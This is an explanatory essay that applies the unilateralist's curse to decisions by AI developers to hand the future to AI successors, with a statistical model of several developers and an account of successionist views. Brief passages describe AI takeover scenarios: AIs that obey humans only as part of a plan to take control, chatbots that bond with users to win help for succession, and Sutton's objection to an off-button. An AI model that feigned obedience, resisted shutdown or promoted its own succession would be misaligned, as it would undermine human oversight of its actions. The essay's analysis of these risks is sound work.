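# The Unilateralist's Curse and Decisions to Accept AI Succession

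## What the unilateralist's curse is and what accepting AI succession means

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to act too often when any one member can act for all of them. The member who rates the action most highly decides, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. AI succession means that AI systems replace humanity in determining the long-run future, whether or not humans survive. Some people think this would be a good outcome, given the right AI. If several actors could each bring it about, the most enthusiastic of them could decide for everyone.

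### Austin's rabbits

The standard example of the curse is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the continent had almost no wild rabbits, though many settlers could have imported some. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier in Victoria, imported some to hunt. He reportedly said that "the introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm". Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) quote this remark in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, the standard account of the curse.

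Twenty-four rabbits landed at Melbourne on Christmas Day, according to *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022). In 1865 Austin told a local newspaper that he had killed 20,000 rabbits on his estate. The rabbits spread by about 100 km a year, a record for an introduced mammal, and within 50 years they occupied an area 13 times as large as their native range in Iberia. They still cost Australian agriculture an estimated $200 million a year, despite long efforts to control them.

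The genetic evidence supports the part of the story that matters most here, which is that one release was enough. Of the 62 mainland Australian rabbits that Alves and colleagues sequenced, 57 belonged to a single genetic group spread over thousands of kilometres, which the team traced to Austin's consignment. But the University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australia rabbit plague puzzle* reports that settlers had brought in rabbits at least 90 times between the arrival of the first five in 1788 and Austin's shipment, and that none of those populations became invasive. The earlier rabbits were mostly domestic, while Austin's had wild ancestry.

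Austin's estimate was not stupid, because rabbits had been harmless for the previous seventy years, but those were a different sort of rabbit. Neither account shows other settlers considering wild rabbits and deciding against them, and Austin acted partly for his own pleasure. The case is a good example of how one person can impose a decision on a whole continent, but a weaker example of honest disagreement about the common good.

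### The curse and its relative in auctions

Bostrom and his co-authors call it a unilateralist situation when each member of a group can undertake an initiative, or spoil it, whatever the others want. One of their invented cases has twenty nations, each able to cool the planet by spraying sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against. The twentieth thinks that the benefits exceed the costs, goes ahead, and the temperature falls for all twenty. Every nation has formed its own estimate of the same quantity, the contribution of the spraying to the common good, and every estimate contains some error. If the true value is negative, then the more nations there are, the likelier it is that at least one of them errs far enough upwards to think it positive. That surplus of action is the curse. (When anyone can block, the bias runs the other way and too little happens.)

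The unilateralist's curse is closely related to the winner's curse, which three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described in 1971. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, the company had won everything it bid on at a lease sale, was short of money for a couple of years afterward, and asked the engineers to prevent a repeat. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) explains the reasoning. Suppose that a tract of seabed is worth the same to every company, and that the companies' experts are right on average. Some experts will still guess far too high and others far too low. The companies with the high guesses bid the most, so the winner has probably overestimated the oil. The winning bid can be far above the next highest. At the 1969 Alaska North Slope sale, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million.

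Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, tested this on 419 business students in Boston. They auctioned lots of coins and paper clips, each lot worth $8, without telling the students the value. The average estimate was $5.13, below the true value, which should have protected the bidders, but the average winning bid was $10.01. The students also knew how many rivals they faced, from a handful up to 25. They did not bid lower against larger fields, although they should have, because beating 25 people is stronger evidence of having overestimated than beating three.

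In the winner's curse, a company that overbids for oil wants the oil for itself and bears the loss, whereas in the unilateralist's curse the decider wants what is good for everyone, and a mistake harms everyone.

The curse can arise even among altruists. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, all the agents are altruists who would drop the initiative at once if they knew it was harmful. Self-interest can also produce bad unilateral decisions, but *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), the working paper behind the article, treats that as a different failure with different causes.

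The model also doesn't require anyone to be an optimist by temperament. Each agent is as likely to guess too low as too high. The bias appears only at the level of the group, because one yes is enough for the action to happen, so the highest guess decides. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. Under that theorem, the average judgment of many reasonably competent people gets closer to the truth as their number grows, whereas here the highest judgment decides, and it gets further away. Actual optimism bias would add to this effect, and could mislead even someone deciding alone.

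Choosing better people is therefore not enough. Even conscientious developers whose estimates were correct on average would, as a group, act too often if each acted on a private estimate. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity," under which such actors become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias.

### What it would mean to accept a successor

The examples in the 2016 article come from fields such as virology, geoengineering and journalism. Applying the argument to AI succession is an inference, and it requires some definitions first.

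A handover (many authors write "handoff") is the act, or series of acts, by which control of the future passes from humans to AI. The value of the handover, V, is how much better or worse it would make the future than not handing over, judged by the common good. The working paper includes in the common good the wellbeing of all persons and "other morally significant individuals", and allows for other kinds of value. If AI successors turned out to have lives that matter, those lives would therefore count towards V.

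People therefore have to judge the sign of V. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that AI systems that disempowered humanity in a hostile takeover would probably go on to build their own civilisation, so anyone who calls the takeover bad for the long run must hold that this civilisation would be worse than a human-controlled one. Most people do hold that, but they are judging something nobody has seen, and well-meaning people can get it wrong in either direction.

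Succession can happen without anyone accepting it. Suppose a company trains a system that it believes is obedient, and the system seizes control. Nobody judged succession to be good, and nobody's estimate of V played any part. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, describes another route without real choice, which he calls "handover to moloch". Moloch is slang among AI safety writers for competitive pressure that drives everyone to a result none of them wanted. Kulveit thinks successionists (people who think replacing humanity with a suitable AI would be good or acceptable) are wrong and dangerous, but he allows that a much wiser humanity might one day decide to hand over after long reflection, which would be acceptance in the full sense.

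The curse applies to handovers that someone chooses, since only a choice rests on an estimate of its value. The distinction between chosen and unchosen handovers is blurry, though, because a developer who considers an AI takeover tolerable, or even fairly good, has less reason to spend money on preventing one and so might accept succession by neglect.

### Trusting AIs and letting them decide

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose group wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, distinguishes two ways of passing control to AIs: handing off trust and handing off decisions. He does so in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), a draft he posted for comment in March. People have handed off trust once some set of AIs could plausibly take over the world if they tried, and people are relying on them not to try. People have handed off decisions once AIs in practice decide the important questions, even if a human still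 signs off on them.

He illustrates the second with a child king and his Grand Vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the Vizier. He illustrates the gap between the two with a charity board hiring a chief executive. A candidate may be honest and willing to leave the moment the board asks, but still be the wrong person to run the charity because their views about risk or its purpose would take it somewhere the board never wanted to go.

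People usually come to trust AIs before they give them formal authority, perhaps long before. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the point of no return comes around September 2027, when a company has an AI called Agent-4 design its own successor. Executives and politicians keep arguing and issuing orders for months afterwards, and the AIs obey because doing so is part of their plan.

This affects who could count as a decider, meaning an actor able to bring about the handover without the others' consent. AI can take over a whole society's decisions only if a great many people go along with it. But a single company can decide to trust an AI, as in the Agent-4 case, and expose everyone else to the risk whether they agreed or not. So the curse, if it applies, probably applies at the trust stage, which is less visible. A company could pass that stage while fully intending to keep humans in charge. Accepting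 succession also requires handing over the large decisions and intending that to last.

One commenter on Kokotajlo's post found the notion of trust hard to define. The commenter pointed out that shareholders could lose everything if all employees everywhere combined against them, yet nobody says that shareholders have "handed off trust" to the working class. The same commenter doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that felt clearly like handing off trust. Kokotajlo liked the analogy and said it left him somewhat dissatisfied with his own terms. If the commenter is right, people might be in a unilateralist situation without noticing, and most of the remedies in the 2016 article work only when people recognise that they are in one.

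*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) models when a person should delegate to an AI, and finds that being willing to delegate every decision requires far more than delegating some. It requires total trust in the agent's beliefs even where its values match one's own, and near-perfect alignment where they don't. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post adds that the AIs would have to be wise, and really try, on open-ended questions where humans can hardly check the answers. Honest judges will differ widely in their estimates of things nobody can check. Bazerman and Samuelson argue that a wider spread of estimates makes the winner's mistake larger, and the same logic should hold for V.

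### What "irreversible" means here

Bostrom and colleagues argue that the curse can arise even when people can undo the initiative, though in a milder form, as lost effort or a wasteful tug-of-war between those who act and those who reverse the action. The curse is worse when the initiative is irreversible. If one nation in twenty wrongly starts a project that the others can stop, the nineteen that saw the error stop it, and the damage is limited to what happened in the meantime. If they can't stop it, their correct judgment doesn't prevent the harm.

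Forethought's essay takes its definition of "lock-in" from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. On their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at some time if there was notable uncertainty before that time about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. This doesn't require change to be impossible, so a handover could be locked in even if those in power were able to reverse it but never wanted to.

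AI makes such persistence easier. Rulers die and their heirs disagree with them, but an AI charged with enforcing a constitution need not die. Its owners can store copies in many places and periodically reload the original to check whether later versions have drifted from its goals.

An AI might also give control back. Nardo (2026), in *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, thinks this likely enough that humans should keep their decision-making institutions intact in the meantime. The AIs might have finished a limited task, for instance, or might know they are misaligned and be honest enough to act on it. But the AIs would make that decision. "Irreversible" here means that the people who judged the handover a mistake no longer have a reliable way to correct it.

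Two further consequences seem to follow. The first is that a decider who refuses this year can still accept the next, unless somebody else's worse successor arrives first, but acceptance is final. The second is that deciders get no practice, because a handover happens only once. Even with practice, only five of the 69 students in an experiment Thaler describes learned to avoid the winner's curse built into a bidding game, which they played twenty times with money at stake and feedback after every round.

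### When the curse applies

Put together, the model and the definitions give four conditions for a curse on succession:

1. Several actors are able to bring about the handover.
2. Each of them judges its value separately and acts on that judgment.
3. They share an aim, the common good, and differ only in their estimates of what serves it.
4. One actor's act is enough.

Each of these could fail. If a single project is far ahead of the rest, there is only one decider, who may be wrong but isn't subject to the curse. If the developers have all read the same books and consult similar AI advisers, their errors will be correlated. The highest estimate will then be closer to the others, and the danger will be that all the developers make the same mistake.

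The third condition seems the least likely to hold. Two developers may agree on every fact about a proposed successor and still disagree about whether a world without humans could be a good one. If that question has a correct answer, one of them is wrong and the model still applies. If it doesn't, they have no common quantity to misjudge, and the one who acts is imposing a preference on the others. That may be worse, but it is a different problem from the unilateralist's curse.

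In the model, the initiative also has the same value whoever undertakes it. This is roughly true of putting sulphate in the stratosphere but much less obviously true of AI succession, because different companies would build different successors. A developer might sincerely think that a handover to its own system would be good and that a handover to a rival's would be a catastrophe.

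## Five developers judging the same successor

 

To set that difficulty aside, suppose that five developers can all deploy the same AI system, perhaps because a copy leaked. Each decides alone whether to hand the future over to it. The handover has a true value V, which no developer knows. Each studies the system and forms an estimate equal to V plus an error. The errors are independent, average zero, and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. A developer whose estimate is above zero hands over the future.

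This is the 2016 model of Bostrom and colleagues, with developers in place of unnamed agents. Value is measured in standard deviations of the estimation error, so a successor with V = −1 is worse than no handover by about the size of a typical error.

Take such a successor. A developer hands over by mistake only if her error is greater than +1, enough to lift her estimate above zero. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no greater than x. She correctly declines with probability F(−V), which here is F(1), or 0.841. The future stays in human hands only if all N developers decline. Because the errors are independent, those probabilities multiply to F(−V)^N. In every other case somebody hands over, so the chance of a mistaken handover is

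P = 1 − F(−V)^N

The table works this out for V = −1. Its last two columns come from standard results about the normal distribution.

| Developers | Chance that at least one hands over | How far the highest estimate exceeds V, on average | Chance that the average of the estimates is above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 0.56 | 8% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 1.03 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 58% | 1.16 | 1.3% |
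| 10 | 82% | 1.54 | 0.1% |

Bostrom and colleagues write that the chance of the wrong outcome passes 50% with four agents. The exact figure for four is 49.9%, so it takes a fifth to pass one half, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. Five careful people who would each be right 84% of the time produce the wrong outcome more often than not.

The chance that at least one of the five developers hands over falls as the successor gets worse, from 84% at V = −0.5 to 11% at V = −2 and below 1% at V = −3, because larger errors are rarer. Multiplying each chance by the harm gives an expected loss of 0.42 at V = −0.5, 0.58 at V = −1 and 0.22 at V = −2. So the curse does the most damage when the successor is clearly bad but not so bad that everyone notices. For five developers, V = −1 is close to the worst case.

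The same rule works almost perfectly when the successor is good. At V = +1, the handover happens unless all five developers wrongly decide against it, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000.

More developers make things worse whenever V is negative, with one exception. In an endnote to their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues prove that P approaches certainty as N grows unless errors have an upper limit and the initiative's harm exceeds that limit. In that case no developer would approve the successor, however many judged it. They add that even a group inclined to pessimism becomes more likely to act wrongly as it grows, provided that its members can still sometimes overestimate the initiative's value by enough.

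### The highest estimate and the average

The second column of the table rises while the last falls, although both describe the same people with the same opinions. High and low errors tend to cancel when the opinions are averaged, but when any one developer can act alone, the outcome depends on the largest upward error.

Condorcet's jury theorem is strictly a result about votes, though Bostrom and colleagues describe it in terms of averages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a group whose members each answer a yes-or-no question. Each member has the same chance, above one half, of being right, independently of the others. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right increases (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

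The five developers satisfy those conditions, since each has an 84% chance of correctly judging a successor with V = −1 to be bad. A majority of them would wrongly favour the handover 3.1% of the time. Averaging their estimates lowers this to 1.3%, because the average also reflects how good or bad each developer thinks the successor is.

### Deciding as if the others had declined

Developers who cannot vote or compare notes can still get much of this benefit by considering when their own decision matters. If any of the other four hands over, the fifth developer's choice changes nothing. Her choice matters only if the other four decline, so she should estimate V assuming that they do. They would have declined because their estimates were lower than hers, so she should lower her own. This adjustment is a form of epistemic deference. Sensible bidders at auctions do the same when they bid less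 than they think the item is worth.

To work out by how much, she needs a prior, which is her view of how good successors tend to be before she examines this one. Bostrom and colleagues use a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. On that prior, a handover is as likely to be good as bad, and successors differ from one another by about as much as developers misjudge them. A lone developer should then weight her prior and her evidence equally. If her estimate is +1, she should expect V to be +0.5, so she should hand over.

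Now suppose that her +1 is the highest of five estimates. The probability she should give to each possible value of V is proportional to

prior(V) × f(x − V) × F(x − V)^(N − 1)

where x is her estimate and f is the probability density of an error. The first two factors are what a lone developer would use. The last is the chance that all the others came in below x, and it shifts the weight towards lower values of V. For x = +1 and N = 5, the expected value of V drops from +0.5 to about −0.09. She should decline, although her private evidence is favourable.

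(The corresponding formula in the 2013 working paper adds up over all possible values of x. As printed it comes to 1/N whatever V is, so it would correct nothing. Somebody always has the highest estimate. That fact becomes informative only when she combines it with what her estimate was.)

If every developer follows the same policy, each hands over only if its estimate exceeds some threshold T. A lone developer should set T at zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that T should be 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. Continuing the calculation gives about 1.13 for five and 1.5 for ten.

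A developer whose estimate equals that threshold, and who assumes that all the others have declined, expects V to be zero, so she is indifferent. That threshold also gives the group the highest expected value, so nobody who shares the group's aim has a reason to depart from it.

With four developers, a threshold of 1 cuts the chance of a mistaken handover at V = −1 from 49.9% to 8.8%, while a good handover at V = +1 still happens 94% of the time. With five developers and a threshold of 1.13, the figures are 8% and 95%. With ten developers, they are about 6% and 97%. So once everyone makes the correction, adding developers no longer raises the risk of a mistaken handover. It slightly lowers that risk and makes a good handover slightly more likely.

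All five developers have to use the threshold to keep the chance of a mistake at V = −1 down to 8%. If one of them instead hands over on any positive estimate, the chance rises to 21%, and it stays at 16% or more however cautious the other four become.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that the usual account of the curse applies only to irrational agents. Its set-up is simpler, adapted from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's (1998) work on juries. Each agent receives a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, and initially plans to act if it is favourable. An agent with a favourable signal then realises that her act matters only if all the others got unfavourable signals. In that case the evidence as a whole is against acting, so she holds back.

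But if all five developers reason this way, none of them ever acts. She can then infer nothing about the others' signals from their inaction, so she should trust her own signal after all.

Agents can escape this loop by acting on a favourable signal only some of the time, at random. With 15 agents, signals that are right 75% of the time and equal concern about both kinds of mistake, each agent with a favourable signal should act with a probability of about 15%. When the action is harmful, someone then takes it about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone simply follows their signal and 2% if a majority decides. Rationality helps these agents less than the threshold helps the five developers, because a yes-or-no signal doesn't let them tell strong evidence from weak.

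The post is right that a perfectly rational agent wouldn't act on her raw estimate. Bostrom and colleagues agree, but they doubt that people can do the calculation or express the value of real initiatives as single numbers. Both doubts seem stronger for a handover to AI than for most other initiatives.

Discussion would not necessarily solve this problem, because developers who start with different priors about succession can exchange all their evidence and still disagree. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people with the same prior cannot disagree if their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Five developers who met these conditions would settle on one estimate, so no estimate would be higher than the others.

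### When the developers share their errors

Real developers read the same papers and run similar tests, so their errors would be correlated. Suppose half the variance of each developer's error comes from a source common to all five, which makes the correlation between any two errors 0.5. The chance of a mistaken handover at V = −1 then falls from 58% to 41%. If the errors are identical, either all five developers hand over or none does, so the risk is the same as with one developer.

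Correlation also weakens the remedy, as the figures for five developers and V = −1 show.

| Correlation between errors | Mistaken handover if one developer is enough | Mistaken handover if the average decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 10% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

Adding more opinions doesn't help much when they are correlated. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the ceiling on this number is usually very low. At a correlation of 0.5 the ceiling is two, so an unlimited number of developers pooling everything they believe would know only as much as two independent developers. They would still approve the bad successor 8% of the time.

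Keeping the developers apart would not make their errors independent either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who never influence one another still make correlated errors if they have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is the normal situation in courtrooms and on many expert panels. The jurors all observe the same evidence, and if it is misleading, adding more jurors doesn't correct the error.

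For a successor, much of that shared evidence would be the system's own behaviour. If it behaved well in every test for reasons that would not last after a handover, all five developers would overestimate it. Each might then be more likely to be wrong than right. In that case Condorcet's result reverses, and the majority of a larger group is more likely to be wrong. Epistemic deference would not help, because it corrects only the part of a developer's error that the others don't share.

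So a developer who finds that all her rivals agree has escaped the curse, but she may have learned little about the successor.

### How many deciders there would be

In AI succession, the number of deciders, N, can vary. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Google's newest model had tied one of Anthropic's on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Both were close behind the Anthropic and OpenAI models that shared first place. If one of these three companies built a system good enough to be a successor, the other two would probably have one within months. With three deciders whose errors are independent, the chance of a mistaken handover is 40% at V = −1.

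Suppose all three decline. Other developers are not far behind, including those that publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a model, which anyone with enough hardware can then use. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found lags of roughly two to six months for several flagship releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in December, was 64 days behind when its weights came out.

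The lag depends on the skill. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. *How far behind are open models*, another LessWrong post, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers may also have private models that are better than the ones they release. Even if the real lag is a year, a refusal by the leaders delays the decision, and then more developers are able to make it. Going from three developers to five raises the chance of a mistake from 40% to 58%, and going to ten raises it to 82%. Developers who declined earlier can also still change their minds.

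A developer working out her threshold should therefore count everyone who will be able to hand over before the decision is settled, not just today's rivals. If she expects ten, her threshold is 1.5. In the model, expecting someone else to hand over eventually gives her no reason to go first, since V is the same whoever acts. If successors differ, she may have a reason, because she may think her own is the least bad.

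Counting everyone who can download a model would overstate N, however. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the recommended set-up for running it needs 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Being able to run a model is also not enough to put it in charge of anything, because a handover would take a great deal of computing power and the cooperation of many people.

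Institutions can reduce the number further. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, notes that most cities could probably afford to spray sulphates into the stratosphere, yet it seems very unlikely that one city would start such a project over the objections of the rest of the world. International negotiation, which developed to solve other problems, also restrains unilateralists. But he thinks society has not yet put such protections in place for future AI.

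The risk also depends on how each company decides. If a handover needed the separate agreement of three people inside each company, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one of five companies would make the mistake at V = −1 would fall from 58% to 2%. The real figure would be higher because colleagues share assumptions, but a company run by one person is clearly more dangerous than one where several people must agree.

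### What the model leaves out

The thresholds depend on the prior, and nobody knows what the prior for a handover should be, because there is no record of past handovers from which to estimate how many turn out well. Mean 0 is a convenient assumption, and a different mean changes the thresholds a lot. A lone developer who starts out expecting V to be −1 needs an estimate above +1 before she should hand over, which is the same threshold that four developers need if they start from 0. Two developers could both apply the correction flawlessly and still act differently because they started with different priors.

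The stakes may also be more asymmetric than a bell curve allows. In the set-up of the LessWrong post on rational unilateralists, an agent who considers accepting a bad handover nine times as bad as missing a good one should act only if she is more than 90% confident that the handover is good. If signals are right 75% of the time, nobody acts on a single signal, so the curse does not arise.

If the ratio is reversed, so that missing a good handover is the greater fear, she should act whenever the chance that the handover is good exceeds 10%. With three agents whose signals are each right 60% of the time, that chance is still 23% even if all three signals are unfavourable, so she should go ahead. With these stakes, her decision depends more on what she thinks would be lost by waiting than on the evidence about the successor.

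Developers would also have no feedback on their errors. The LessWrong post cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues that found firms bidding in US federal auctions to be impressively rational about the winner's curse. An oil company that has drilled many tracts can check how far off its geologists' estimates were, but a developer can't do this for handovers, so she doesn't know how large her typical error is. Armstrong expects large errors in such cases because, with little data, people's conclusions depend heavily on their models. Their views then spread out, and the curse "bites harder".

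If the standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the chance that at least one of the five developers makes a mistaken handover rises from 58% to 84%. Suppose the developers know about the curse and set their threshold at 1.13 because they believe the standard deviation is 1. If it is actually 2, the chance of a mistaken handover is still 54%.

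## Developers who welcome succession

The five developers in the model are right about successors on average, and all of them want what is best for everyone. Some real people in AI start out in favour of a handover, and a few of them work at or have run companies that might build a successor. The AI researcher Andrew Critch named this view successionism.

### Mind children and worthy successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children" and published a book under that title in 1988. In a passage that Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Moravec says he is less alarmed than many people because he regards these machines as our offspring, "ourselves in more potent form". In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) credits Moravec's book with inspiring a generation of "digital utopians", his name for people who expect digital life to arrive and are almost certain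 it will be good.

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta also compares AIs with children. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and he received the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, in 2025. In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. He complains that much of the discussion about AI assumes people should have such a button. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

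The comparison with parents who stop controlling a grown child is weakest when applied to the unilateralist's curse. A developer who hands control to an AI puts it in charge of everyone else's future, which parents don't do when they let a child go.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done the most to organise people around the idea of AI succession. He thinks the aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". WIRED reported this definition in its coverage of a symposium he held in 2025, which brought about 100 guests to a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. Faggella told the reporter that the event was about a "posthuman transition", not about AI that serves humanity as a tool forever.

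He held another symposium that September, at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes his talk there. He suggested that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He said that humanity carries it now but may not be its best carrier, and that if AI could spread it much further, perhaps people should let it. The audience applauded loudly. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told the Vox reporter that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

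Faggella's definition is demanding enough that someone could accept it and still reject every system companies have built so far. A person could also believe in a worthy successor but want governments to agree on one before anybody acted, or want developers to wait until they could recognise one. Someone who held either view would be accepting a remedy for the curse. In the model, people are dangerous if they are willing to act alone, and someone can approve of succession without being willing to do that.

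### What Larry Page said to Elon Musk

The best-known successionist remark is from Google co-founder Larry Page, who, in an argument, reportedly called his friend Elon Musk a speciesist for preferring humans to future digital minds.

Tegmark, a physicist who witnessed the argument, dates it to 18 July 2015, at a party that Musk and his then wife gave in Napa Valley. By his account, Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page accused Musk of being "specieist", of treating some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon.

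*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar account, based on interviews with two guests. The guests are unnamed, so this account may not be independent of Tegmark's. In this version, Page expected that humans would eventually merge with machines and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best one won.

Musk's own version is harsher. In a 2025 deposition for his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped to found, he said the conversation took place at Page's house and recalled Page describing AI as "our successors", according to Mother Jones' *The Oligarchy Is Afraid of Itself Too* (2026). In court in April 2026, he testified that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’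 mission* gives the fullest wording of this testimony. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, which Fortune covered in 2023, dates the argument to 2013. The two men may well have had this argument more than once.

The insult is well supported, because a witness with no stake in the lawsuit published an account of it nine years before the trial. For the remark about extinction, we have only Musk's word. He gave it under oath, but he was trying to show a jury that his motives for founding OpenAI had been pure. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that OpenAI's lawyer told the same jury Musk had lost a power struggle and was nursing his "sour grapes". The jury rejected the suit in May, but the suit concerned OpenAI's shift to profit, so the verdict did not settle what Page said. None of these accounts includes a reply from Page.

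According to Tegmark, Page predicts that digital life will turn out well, a prediction that could be wrong. Musk instead describes Page as largely indifferent to whether humans survive.

### How many could act on it

Moravec, Sutton and Faggella argue for succession, but from outside the leading AI companies. Page, by contrast, was still chief executive of Google in 2015. Google owned DeepMind, which was then the clear leader in the field. Tegmark guessed that if superintelligent digital life took over the universe in his own lifetime, it would be because of Page's decisions. Several companies now share the lead, so no single person has that much influence.

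Vox names other powerful people as sympathisers, but the evidence is mixed. It is clear for Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement and has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once told Verdon in a post that "you cannot outaccelerate me". But people can want to build AI quickly and still want humans to stay in charge of it, and Altman's joke about acceleration doesn't show that he would accept a successor.

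The evidence on how common the view is among AI researchers in general is poor. Vox reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York symposium and concludes that successionism is not a fringe view. But attending does not imply agreement. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went to argue that AI should remain a tool, and not all of the guests who wanted to merge with AI or improve the human species called themselves successionists. Faggella, the organiser, told Carson that he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with him, which suggests that Faggella thinks the view is rare elsewhere. Online estimates that 5–10% of people in AI development hold the view are informal impressions, with no sample or question wording to examine.

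Even a rare view could matter when a single actor can bring about succession. Suppose that 5% of the people who might lead an AI company would welcome it. If five companies each draw a leader at random from this group of candidates, the chance that at least one leader welcomes succession is 23%. With ten companies, it is 40%. The share among leaders may differ from the share among researchers, and a researcher who approves of succession normally can't hand anything over without colleagues. But Qureshi summarises an argument, which also applies to employees, that so few people can build frontier AI that their personal beliefs influence decisions affecting all of civilisation.

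### A developer who overrates successors

The simplest way to model a welcoming developer is to assume that she shares the others' aim but is biased, overrating every successor by 1, the size of a typical error. For a successor with V = −1, her estimates centre on zero, so she hands over half the time instead of 16%. The other four developers decline as often as before. The table shows the effect on the group.

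| The five developers, at V = −1 | Mistaken handover if one developer is enough | Mistaken handover if the average decides |
|---|---|---|
| None is biased | 58% | 1.3% |
| One overrates V by 1 | 75% | 3.7% |
| One overrates V by 2 | 92% | 9% |
| One underrates V by 1 | 51% | 0.4% |
| One overrates V by 1, another underrates it by 1 | 71% | 1.3% |

An optimist raises the risk much more than an equally biased pessimist lowers it, because the optimist can act for everyone while the pessimist can only hold herself back. When a group contains one of each, the risk is therefore higher than if neither were biased, even though their biases average out.

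The thresholds from the previous section don't remove this problem. Even if all five developers wait for an estimate above 1.13, the chance of a mistaken handover rises from 8% to 19% when one of them overrates V by 1. The threshold protects against random errors of a known size. A developer who knew that she overrated successors could also subtract that bias from her estimate, but few people can measure it in themselves.

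A developer might overrate successors because of a mistake that Kulveit often finds in successionist arguments. People defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen by default would be good. A developer who does this credits the available successor with the merits of the best one she can imagine.

### Why builders might be drawn to the idea

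Kulveit also has a broader explanation, based on how ideas spread, that deliberately sets aside whether they are true. Most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic argument that it is dangerous because humans would struggle to stay in control of minds much more powerful than their own, yet they speed up the work anyway. This is uncomfortable because hardly anyone is willing to see themselves as a villain. People also find it sad to think about becoming obsolete and dreadful to think about extinction, and they like to be on the winning side. An idea that relieves this discomfort has an advantage over its competitors, whether or not it is true.

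Successionism relieves the tension of building AI while fearing the result very well, because it casts the developer as a hero and the feared outcome as a good one. Kulveit thinks it is one of the less common ways to relieve that tension. Developers can also tell themselves that the risk is small, or that it's better for the good guys to build AI first.

He expects the ideology to form from ideas already circulating in the culture. Contempt for humanity makes its replacement seem less tragic. Campaigns against racism and cruelty to animals supply the argument that favoring humans is speciesist, and talk of inevitable progress makes humanity's defeat seem fated. AI systems may also spread softer versions, since a chatbot persona that claims to be conscious or bonds with its user is more likely to get people's help. If developers absorb such ideas from the AIs they consult, their errors will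 be correlated as well as biased.

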